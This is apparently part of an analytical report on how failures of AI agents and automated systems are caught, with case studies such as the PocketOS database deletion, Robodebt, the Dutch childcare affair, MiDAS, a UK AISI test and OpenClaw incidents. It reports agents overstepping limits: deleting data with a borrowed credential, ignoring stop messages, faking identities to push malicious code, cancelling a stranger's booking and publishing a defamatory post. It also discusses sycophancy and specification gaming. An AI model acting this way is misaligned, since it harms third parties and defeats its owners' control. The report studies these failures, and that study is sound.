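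In this incident, an agent with wide permissions overreached. The agent's written "confession" is weak evidence of why it happened, because a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation (Live Science, *'I violated every principle I was given'*). The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. If so, it destroyed the live data by mistake, but it still overreached by taking a credential from an unrelated file to delete a volume. Railway's account agrees with Crane's on that part.

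The two accounts differ on the safeguards. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that its backups were on the same volume as the data, so the newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab replies for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, although the company had not made the right choice obvious, and that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive was in touch with Crane, two days after the deletion.

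Crane didn't know a backup existed, so he could not use it. On Saturday morning, people arrived at car rental offices to collect vehicles, and the offices had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

A delay before permanent deletion would have been the surest ordinary control for limiting the loss. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made through its website, but the older interface that the agent used had no such delay. With one, Crane could have reversed the agent's error. Narrower tokens are also sensible, but Railway's project tokens mainly restrict where a token works, so a token for managing the live site's addresses might still have been able to delete its database. A separate backup that PocketOS controlled and had practiced restoring would have shortened the outage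 whatever Railway did.

PocketOS's project rules and the coding tool's built-in instructions were supposed to prevent destructive actions. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advice to a model, and that the systems an agent connects to must enforce the limits. Within days, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the interface for all its customers. Publicity probably helped, since Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and a small firm with the same problem but no audience might have waited longer for the change.

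### Whether agents overwhelm review

The damage at PocketOS was obvious, but a firm that uses agents to write software can accumulate defects while everything keeps running. One worry is that agents produce more work than people can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the records of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that are accepted into the product) per engineer. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers were not just splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

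Review did not keep pace with the company's pull requests, which rose to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Together, these figures imply that for every 11 pull requests that once went without human review, about 99 now did. The share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and their coverage rose from about 19% to 84%.

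Yet the share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. Developers revert a change when they notice a problem, trace it to that change, and find undoing the change easier than repairing it. The result is reassuring about failures of that kind, but it gives little evidence about security holes that nobody has found, faults that someone fixes with a further change, or code that works but will be hard to maintain.

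A flat revert rate can hide a decline in quality. Suppose 4% of changes are defective and developers notice and revert half of them, so the revert rate is 2%. If the defect rate doubles to 8% and developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%, but the share of changes with an undetected defect has tripled from 2% to 6%.

He and colleagues looked for other signs of trouble and found mixed evidence. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature there. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall, but the data can't show whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they can't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

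*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. Human reviewers approved or otherwise formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower. But by June 2026, the number of reviewer comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for AI-assisted code and 46% for other code. Because comments fell for both, AI-written code can't fully explain the drop unless much of the AI use went undetected or reviewers had less time for everything.

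So the claim that business use overwhelms review is right about how closely people read code, at least in these organizations. Neither study shows how much harm followed. Surveys by companies that sell controls for agents can't show this either, because a manager who reports that an agent has acted unexpectedly could mean a deleted database or a misfiled email. These companies also have a financial interest in managers being worried about agents.

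### What catches failures, and how fast

The time it takes for someone to respond varies enormously between cases.

| Case | Who bore the harm | Time to a response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | The firm and its customers | Crane alerted Railway within 10 minutes of the deletion |
| GPT-4o update | Users | OpenAI recognized the problem two days after completing the release |
| Character.AI | Young users, as the lawsuits allege | The company announced its ban on minors' open-ended chats a year after Garcia sued |
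| Autopilot recall | Drivers and people they hit | Tesla issued the recall almost six years after the earliest crashes NHTSA analyzed |
| Fatal Autopilot crash in Key Largo, Florida | A couple beside a parked car | A jury reached its verdict more than six years after the crash |

The firm that bore its own losses responded fastest. OpenAI also reacted quickly, even though the harm fell on its users, because many of them noticed the change and the company could reverse it with software. Courts and regulators take longer, partly because they have to establish what happened, and doing so is worth some delay.

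*Customers* can punish a seller by leaving, but only if they notice a failure and have a better alternative. Even a serious failure may not drive them away. Days after losing his database, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day. He may be right that the benefits outweigh the risk, but when customers stay as he did, the companies selling these tools lose little business from such failures.

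*Liability* can make a seller pay for harm that its customers or strangers would otherwise bear. In Key Largo, a Tesla with Autopilot on hit a couple at about 62 miles per hour after its driver bent down to look for his phone. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla said the driver alone was to blame, but the jury found the company 33% responsible and ordered it to pay $243 million, and a judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal (2026). If the verdict survives, sellers will have a strong reason to design for careless customers too.

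The verdict may be overturned or reduced. In July, three state attorneys general asked the appeals court to throw it out or cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026). The cap would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation.

Liability is also less useful against a company that can't pay. A carmaker of Tesla's size can afford $243 million, but an award that large could bankrupt a start-up and leave the people its product harmed with only part of the money.

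*Regulators* can act on a pattern that no single customer can see, as NHTSA did with Autopilot. They can also act against marketing that encourages overtrust. In December 2025 the California DMV found the name "Autopilot" misleading. Its *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) reports that Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing to avoid a 30-day suspension of its licenses. The DMV had filed its case two years earlier, over advertising that began in 2021.

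Insurers could in principle act before an accident, by charging more or refusing cover unless a firm limits its agents' credentials and keeps tested backups in a separate place. This would suit failures like the PocketOS deletion, which happen at a known time and cause a measurable financial loss. It would help much less when a software team gradually loses its understanding of its code, or when a customer welcomes bad advice.

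All these checks are weakest for failures that users enjoy. Someone who made a bad investment after a chatbot praised the idea may blame the market, and someone it encouraged to cut off a friend may be grateful. Neither complains or stops using the product, and neither has obvious grounds to sue. Customers catch almost none of these failures, so *c* in the harm formula is close to zero, while *N* may rise because people use the product more. Overtrust in Autopilot had some of the same appeal, since a car is more pleasant to use when it rarely prompts the driver to pay attention.

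To find such failures, a seller needs measures that don't depend on whether the user was pleased. For example, it could ask a model the same question while stating opposite opinions, and count how often the answer changes to match. Independent experts could rate the model's advice without knowing what the user wanted to hear. Acting on the results may mean holding back a version that users prefer, which OpenAI committed to doing after the GPT-4o episode.

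## Government agencies

People claiming benefits cannot switch to another welfare office the way customers can leave a company whose product fails. A civilian agency applies one set of rules to a whole population. Its decisions have legal force, so a finding that someone owes money can lead to docked wages or a withheld tax refund. People can appeal, but the process is usually slow and formal. Ministers tend to judge the agency by how much it spends and recovers. Those totals appear in the budget, while the harm from a wrong decision falls mostly on the household that receives it.

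These conditions should make a misspecified objective especially harmful:

1. An agency treats similar cases alike, so a wrong rule produces the same error in every case it covers.
2. The agency's decision stands until the person affected disproves it, and that person may not have the documents, money or health to do so.
3. The agency learns of its errors mainly from appeals, so it hears nothing from people who pay up or give up.
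4. A successful appeal corrects one decision, but the rule stays in force until someone with authority over it accepts that the rule is wrong.

A wrong target could do great harm before anyone corrects it. Official inquiries and audits in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan show how this happened with earlier automated systems.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people it had overpaid. Entitlement to benefits depended on what a person earned in each two-week period, but employers often reported only a yearly total. The department's system divided that total evenly across the year. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared while on benefits, the system treated their income as under-reported, and the person had to prove otherwise.

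Suppose a casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims benefits only while she is out of work and reports her income truthfully. Under a made-up rule, the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. She has no income in the 13 fortnights when she claims, so she is entitled to the full $500 each time and owes nothing.

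The tax record shows $26,000 for the year, which the system averages to $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have been entitled to only $75 a fortnight, so the system calculates an overpayment of $425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights the debt comes to $5,525, and the scheme's 10% penalty raises it to about $6,078. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but people who move on and off benefits are among the least likely to have a steady income.

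A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the department had treated a mismatch with tax data only as a reason to open a file before the scheme began. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details when necessary. By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending 20,000 notices a week.

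The people who received the notices had little chance of disproving a debt. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months, but the department now asked about income from up to five years earlier. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to make people respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people had made contact, and the system averaged the income of those who did not respond. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaged income, 76% of those who had been through the online scheme.

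People inside the government knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Within weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that left out averaging and said no new law was needed.

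The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the policy department while the proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It found no corrupt conduct by the four other people investigated.

Later warnings failed for different reasons. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported, with considerable input from the department's staff, that the system's rules reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the failed check helped the error continue. Members of an appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those people's debts but kept using averaging for everyone else, which was easier because the tribunal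 didn't publish these rulings. In August 2018 outside solicitors wrote in a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, but the government never had the draft finalized.

In *Justice for Robodebt*, Greggery (2023), who was senior counsel assisting the royal commission, describes how two court cases ended the scheme. In the first, brought by a university student named Masterton, the department reduced her debt to zero, and the parties then argued over whether the court still needed to rule. The department could not do this in the second case, brought by a woman named Amato, because the facts did not allow it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's top legal adviser, concluded that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. A minister stopped the practice on November 19, 2019, five years after the first legal warning.

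The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled another $1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. Masterton's case also suggests that the fourth premise is too mild. Besides ignoring the general lesson of an appeal, an agency can concede individual cases to try to keep a court from ruling on the method.

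### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents buy childcare themselves, and the state pays part of the cost in advance through an allowance. Parents must pay the rest and be able to prove that they did. For years the tax authority, which administered the allowance, demanded the whole year's allowance back if it found an error. For example, a family that received €10,000 but could not show that it had paid the last €200 of its own share could have to repay all €10,000. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, reports in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that some families had received around €30,000 a year.

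Parliament had not explicitly required this "all or nothing" approach. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the authority asked the State Advocate, a government lawyer, about the approach in 2009. He replied that the authority could instead judge each case on its merits and reduce the allowance, and he called the strict reading only "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading anyway and defended it in court. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it, and officials then treated the rulings as proof that they had no choice.

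The authority also had a financial reason to look for fraud. In 2013, after it emerged that a gang had used fake addresses to claim other benefits, the finance ministry arranged €25 million for extra checks. The authority had to recoup that amount every year by reducing incorrect awards. *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a Dutch House of Representatives inquiry, concluded that arrangements like this encouraged officials to look for fraud even where there was none.

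A special team investigated childcare providers it suspected, and the authority stopped payments to whole groups of their clients. Senior officials assumed, without data, that 80% of these parents were in the wrong. Between 2012 and 2019 the authority also judged 25,000 to 35,000 people guilty of malice or gross negligence, which denied them a repayment plan based on what they could afford. A later random check found that 94% of these judgments were unjustified by the standards of 2020, because the authority had no clear evidence, had not properly recorded its reasons, or had not shared them with the parents.

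Many people knew part of the problem. From 2012 onward, officials told ministers about individual cases of severe repayments, but usually presented them as fraud. The finance ministry ran the allowance while the social affairs ministry set the policy, so each could leave the problem to the other. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser wrote a memo recommending compensation for one group of parents. Managers rejected the advice, and parliament did not see the full memo until December 2020. The national ombudsman published a critical report in August 2017, but the responsible minister thought it described an isolated case.

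Persistent questions from journalists and members of parliament made that position hard to maintain. On October 23, 2019, the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court, reversed its interpretation. The cabinet introduced proportionate repayments that December, ten years after the State Advocate's advice. The courts ended Robodebt, but the Council of State had helped keep the wrong rule in place.

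Refunds could not undo all of the harm. A special committee found that authorities had removed 2,000 to 3,000 children from affected homes and that the benefits scandal had played a crucial role in the removals (Dutch News, *Children of benefit scandal parents still pay the price*, 2025). The committee interviewed 35 children and 61 parents who had volunteered, so its interviews can't establish how many families would have kept their children without the debt.

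The compensation for parents wrongly treated as fraudsters may have gone wrong too. According to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a $47 million system, in October 2013, according to a Guardian article quoted by Boing Boing (2016). MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it flagged 53,633 fraud cases by mid-2015. Michigan's penalties were the highest in the country, at four times the amount in question, and the state also took money from wages and tax refunds.

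According to records reported by Government Technology, officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before August 2015, when they stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases without human involvement. They would neither confirm nor deny that MiDAS had trouble importing data from a 30-year-old mainframe. If bad data caused the false accusations, MiDAS is weaker evidence about misspecified objectives than Robodebt is, but it is still good evidence about appeals.

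Michigan's unemployment agency gave many people inadequate notice of the fraud accusations against them, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). The backlog of appeals grew to more than 26,000 by April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). When people appealed, judges upheld the fraud finding only 8% of the time.

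An agency that loses 92% of its appeals could tell itself that only the wrongly accused bother to appeal. Michigan later tested that idea by reviewing more than 62,000 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. It reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70%, and refunded $20.8 million, WKAR (2017) reports. So appeals had missed tens of thousands of wrong findings. (Other reviews found different rates. An early one found that 93% of its cases were wrong, while the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives 47.5% for the cases reviewed in the first months of that year. They covered different sets of cases, so none of these figures is the system's overall error rate.)

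A random audit of five unappealed findings would have been enough to find the problem. If 70% of all unappealed findings were wrong, a sample of that size would have included at least one wrong finding more than 99% of the time. The agency would not have needed a claimant to complain, though the reviewer would have needed access to the evidence and enough time to recognize the mistake.

In the run-up to a critical report by the state's auditor general, the agency began requiring staff to check fraud findings. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the audit helped bring about the change. Correcting old cases took two more years, and the state didn't drop criminal charges against 186 people until July 2017.

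| Practice | First documented warning | End of the practice | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income averaging in Robodebt | November 2014 | November 2019 | A court challenge to the method |
| All-or-nothing repayment in the Netherlands | 2009 | Late 2019 | A reversal by the highest administrative court, after pressure from journalists and parliament |
| Fraud findings by MiDAS alone | Before August 2014 | August 2015 | The agency itself, shortly before a critical audit |

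### What the cases can show about AI

These systems were much simpler than a language model, and none of the inquiries found one that could have followed its deployer's intentions but didn't. Robodebt's software divided incomes by the number of fortnights, as officials had designed it to. The cases therefore show how agencies treat a machine's error, or their own error repeated by a machine, but they can't show how a misaligned model would behave.

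*Reframing AI Loss of Control* treats the Dutch affair as a case of an AI system with a misaligned goal. This is hard to accept as an explanation of the whole affair, because the tax authority adopted the all-or-nothing approach in 2009 and only introduced the computer system that allowed large-scale checks in 2011.

That system did include something closer to modern AI, a risk model that learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and selected suspicious ones for staff to check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. Such a model can also learn to repeat an agency's past mistakes if staff have wrongly marked honest applications as incorrect. It is unclear how much of the harm came from the model, partly because the 2020 parliamentary inquiry did not cover risk profiles.

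The institutional lesson from these cases applies to alignment failures better than the technical one does. In Australia and the Netherlands, lawyers told officials in writing what was wrong, but the errors continued for years. As at Minab, an institution that disregards clear warnings would probably do no better when a system fails without warning.

### Language models and agents in the same offices

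A language model could catch some errors that Robodebt's software could not. If the casual worker's file contained her payslips, a capable model would probably notice that her income varied and averaging gave the wrong answer. But that would help her only if the model could raise the problem and someone with authority over the rule had to respond. Some Robodebt employees already understood the problem. One told the head of the department that her message to staff, which denied any change in how it assessed income, was misleading. The department practically ignored the warning.

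An agency's critics also cannot count on a model to refuse to help with an unlawful scheme. When Claude refused some of the CDC's legitimate prompts, the agency and the supplier changed how the agency used the model. That was sensible, but officials who were wrongly confident that a scheme was lawful could ask for a similar change.

Language models could also make a wrong rule harder to challenge. Robodebt applied one formula to everyone, so a court could reject the method in a single case. A model might weigh the same facts differently in two files, and the agency could say that it had considered each person individually. Lawyers would then have to compare many decisions to find the common error. A model can write a fluent explanation for every decision, but the explanation may not describe what determined the outcome. A record of the evidence, instructions and model version would be more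 useful in an appeal.

*Sycophancy* could be especially damaging in legal and policy work. After the public outcry over Robodebt, the policy department obtained a second opinion from the lawyer who had approved the 2014 advice. Her new opinion supported averaging as a last resort. The royal commission found that this opinion was wrong and that a more senior official had pressured her. A sycophantic model could give an official the same answer in seconds, without pressure. The official could also keep rephrasing the question until the answer was favorable, and colleagues might see only the last version.

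*Specification gaming* could arise if an agent were given a target such as the amount of debt it identifies. The agent might learn to ask for documents that people are unlikely to have, because a missing reply counts as a debt. Each request could look like ordinary diligence. The agency would find the problem only if it measured how many debts were correct, including those nobody had disputed.

### Bureaucracy as a safeguard

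Government procedure also has advantages over how most companies and individuals use agents. Agencies keep records, give reasons and answer to auditors, ombudsmen, courts and parliaments. Few people harmed by a company's chatbot could expect an inquiry on the scale of the royal commission, which obtained more than 958,000 documents, heard 115 witnesses and could reconstruct decisions from eight years earlier.

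The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) found serious and systemic failings in all branches of government but said that the rule-of-law mechanisms eventually worked. That is fair, but the mechanisms took a decade to work, during which families lost savings and sometimes homes. The 2024 Dutch inquiry concluded that the underlying patterns were still in place and that more scandals could follow.

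Slow review can limit the harm from a bad method. When Australian staff reviewed 20,000 files a year, a bad method could affect only a limited number of people. Automation removed this limit while appeals remained slow, so the delay came after the accusation, when it no longer protected people.

Putting the delay before the harm would also limit *overreach*. Suppose an agent that is only allowed to recommend debts finds a way to issue them. If the payment system can't collect any money for 30 days, and can't collect disputed debts until someone has reviewed them, staff have time to discover what the agent did. The rule should not apply to restoring payments, because a family without income can't wait 30 days.

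The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended pausing debt recovery during a dispute unless a law expressly allows it. Several of its other recommendations address specific ways in which warnings were lost:

- Agencies should tell people when they use automated decisions, explain the process in plain language, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.
- A public body should have the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.
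- The tribunal should publish initial rulings that involve significant legal conclusions.
- Departments should finalize draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not.

Publishing Robodebt's rules would have exposed the income averaging to anyone who understood the benefits system. Publishing a language model's instructions would reveal less, because the same instructions can produce different results with a different model or file. An auditor with access to the model's decisions would be more useful. Human sign-off is a weaker remedy, because Green's criticism of oversight policies applies to a benefits clerk who has a long queue and no time to investigate.

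Greggery notes that the Australian government accepted all but one of the recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman were in place. These changes should make it harder to hide legal advice, but they don't remove the political reward for promising large savings from reducing welfare fraud. The royal commissioner warned that reform would depend on the will of the government of the day.

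### When the state tests the models

Governments also run AI models to test their capabilities. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organizations. Unlike the benefits cases, this incident involved capable models that overstepped their task.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise that staff ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

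The 10 runs don't give a reliable failure rate. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. The institute's account is more useful for explaining how a specialist safety organization let this happen:

- *Access.* Staff deliberately gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. They had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.
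- *Task design.* In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond the intended scope. This was not the whole cause, because agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions.
- *Instructions.* Staff did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because such instructions had not seemed necessary.
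- *Monitoring.* No system watched the test for improper actions as it ran.

The improper actions began on July 25, four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. AISI had little time to redesign its exercise, but enough to suspend it or restrict its internet access. Anthropic acted faster, stopping its cybersecurity tests two days after the disclosure.

AISI responded much faster once it noticed the problem. On July 28 its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the alert came from general security monitoring, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

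*AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident* (Liu and Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic pointed out the test had used "deliberately permissive conditions", with no specific restrictions on internet use. Anthropic is correct, and the institute is therefore responsible for the setup, but the permissive conditions don't explain why the model chose to deceive strangers. Those people had no say in the test and no way of knowing that a government body was behind the fake accounts.

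AISI had different incentives from a benefits agency because its job is to discover dangerous behavior. An embarrassing incident is also a useful finding for AISI, whereas admitting that Robodebt was unlawful meant giving up promised savings. AISI informed GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its account, and worked with the company to notify the affected users. Australia's government, by contrast, learned of the Medicare breach about three months late. AISI also planned an outside review by METR and began auditing its past tests for similar behavior. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block improper actions during a test.

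## Hobbyists and individuals

Hobbyists who run an agent at home have no security team like the one that stopped AISI's test, no procedures to follow, and usually no duty to tell anyone when the agent fails.

Whether anyone other than the hobbyist can monitor or restrict a model's use depends on where the model runs. The supplier of a rented model can monitor the session, refuse a request or close the account, but nobody else can do this with an open-weight model on the hobbyist's own machine. An agent program that runs locally may still use a rented model. OpenClaw, for example, runs on the owner's computer but can send its requests to a rented model, whose supplier can monitor them.

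There are four reasons to expect this setting to amplify overreach:

1. Owners grant wide permissions for convenience, because an agent that can't open an inbox can't tidy it.
2. No second person looks at what the agent does.
3. Strangers bear part of the harm, though they never agreed to the agent's use.
4. Many people run copies of a few models and programs, so one flaw can cause failures in many places at once.

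On the other hand, a private person has little money and few accounts for an agent to misuse. Owners can often reverse the loss, and they feel many errors immediately, unlike an official who wrongly stops a family's payments. This argument is strongest when the agent harms its owner rather than someone else.

### How OpenClaw spread

The developer Peter Steinberger began OpenClaw in November 2025. The free program connects a model to its owner's messaging apps, files and accounts. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reports that the program breaks a goal into steps, installs the tools it needs and alerts the owner only when it needs a password or payment details. By mid-February 2026, about 196,000 people had starred the project on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Willison.

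*Agents Unleashed* reports that in one week, users sent more than a million agents to set up accounts on Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents. The agents' activities also led to cost overruns, exposed credentials and security breaches. One person can run many agents, so there may have been fewer users than agents. Still, some individuals take risks that few institutions would, such as giving a three-month-old program access to their email.

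The program's early security record supports the fourth premise. MITRE (2026), a nonprofit that researches security for the US government, analyzed a flaw that let an attacker take over an owner's computer after one click on a malicious link. The attacker could then turn off the agent's requests for confirmation. The flaw was a security hole, not an alignment failure, but every copy of the affected versions had it. A bad tendency in a popular model would spread the same way, and each owner would have to discover it separately.

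### A loss that fell on the owner

Summer Yue had given her agent access to her inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program compresses a long session's history to make room for more. By her account, the agent lost her instruction to wait during compaction.

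The agent then began deleting everything old that was not on its list of messages to keep. Yue noticed within minutes and sent three messages between 6:01 and 6:03 pm telling it to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports only that it tried to delete them. The agent's notes describe moving messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have recovered at least some of them.

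If the model could no longer read the instruction, the deletions began as a capability failure rather than an alignment failure. The ignored stop messages are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the model received them while it was working. Yue had also tried to make the agent more cautious. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply to a commenter, in which she said she had removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find.

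Yue's trial run could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A colleague might have suggested a trial on a copy of the real inbox, although Yue works on alignment and was better placed than most owners to think of it herself.

Her case supports the second premise and much of the reply. Nobody else was watching, but she felt the effects of the error at once, had a strong reason to stop it and bore most of the loss.

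### Losses that fell on strangers

Owners have less reason to stop an agent that helps them at someone else's expense. In August 2026 Willison quoted a message from an OpenClaw agent that had found that an Australian gym's booking site did not check who was canceling a reservation. The agent had tested this by canceling the place of the first person on a waiting list, which moved its owner from fourth to third.

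The quoted message does not include the owner's request. If the owner had asked only for a place in the class, the agent overreached, but if they had told it to get them up the list by any means, this was at least partly misuse. The agent did not conceal what it had done, but it told only the owner, who benefited. The agent ran on a rented model, Claude Opus 4.6, whose supplier can monitor its use, but this did not prevent the cancellation.

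The best-documented attack on a stranger had happened six months earlier. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free charting tool downloaded about 130 million times a month. He and his colleagues had received so many poor AI-written contributions that they required a person who understood the code to vouch for each one. In February an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it under this rule.

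The agent searched for information about Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh writes that the post presented invented details as fact. He found out about it when the agent posted a link under the closed request. The agent later published an apology but continued to submit code to other projects.

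The agent's anonymous operator came forward in mid-February and described the project as a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent had its own accounts, a schedule for finding projects, writing code, submitting it and checking for replies, and permission to blog. The operator says he gave it little guidance and neither ordered the post nor read it beforehand. He says he responded to the criticism that followed by telling the agent to "act more professional". He left it running for six days after the attack appeared. He then shut it down by deleting the virtual machine and server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

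### How much the operator steered the agent

Some commenters doubted that the agent had acted alone, and Willison noted that an owner can easily prompt an agent to do this. Shambaugh examined the agent's GitHub activity and reports, in a later installment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the post appeared eight hours in. This is good evidence that software did the work, but the operator could still have requested the attack in a single message. Shambaugh came to believe the operator's denial, but nobody has independently confirmed it, and the operator had an obvious interest in making it.

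Even if the denial is true, the operator influenced the agent through a file describing its personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down or let people intimidate it, along with encouragement to call things out. It prohibited being an "asshole" or leaking private information, but everything else was "fair game". The agent could edit this file, so the final text doesn't show who wrote each line. In the Workerville experiment, which runs on OpenClaw, resentful notes in an agent's memory made harmful actions more common.

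If the operator ordered the post, the case is misuse. If he didn't, it is partly a badly specified task, because he asked for a combative agent with few limits, and partly an alignment failure, because the agent broke one of its few rules. Shambaugh thinks the distinction matters less than people assume, since either way someone has shown that personalized harassment takes little effort and is hard to trace. That is true for victims, but the distinction matters for prevention, because a different model or a better-written file might prevent an attack the operator didn't order but wouldn't stop an operator who wanted one.

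The third premise fits this case well. The operator lost nothing when the post appeared, and he or she found the results interesting, while Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a response. About a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent. Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how these agents worked and had removed much of his personal information from the internet.

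The news site Ars Technica then made a separate AI error in its coverage when its senior AI reporter used a tool that invented quotations and attributed them to Shambaugh. Within days the site retracted the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologized under his own name. Ars Technica had editors and a reputation to lose, but nobody could put similar pressure on MJ Rathbun's operator because nobody knew who he was.

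### When many small losses outweigh a large one

The losses in these cases were modest, as we would expect if the reply is right. But the harm formula includes the number of actions as well as the average loss. The table uses made-up figures to compare one company with 100,000 hobbyists whose agents fail equally often.

| Quantity | One company | 100,000 hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per month (*N*) | 1 million | 30 million, or 300 each |
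| Share that fail (*f*) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of failures caught in time (*c*) | 90% | 30% |
| Average loss from a missed failure (*L*) | $1,000 | $20 |
| Expected harm per month (*H*) | $100,000 | $420,000 |

Each hobbyist causes only $4.20 of expected harm a month, so about 24,000 of them together cause as much as the company. If the hobbyists could also catch 90% of failures, the harm from all 100,000 would fall to $60,000. No hobbyist has much reason to make that effort to prevent a few dollars of harm, but a single change to the program they all use might catch the failures for them.

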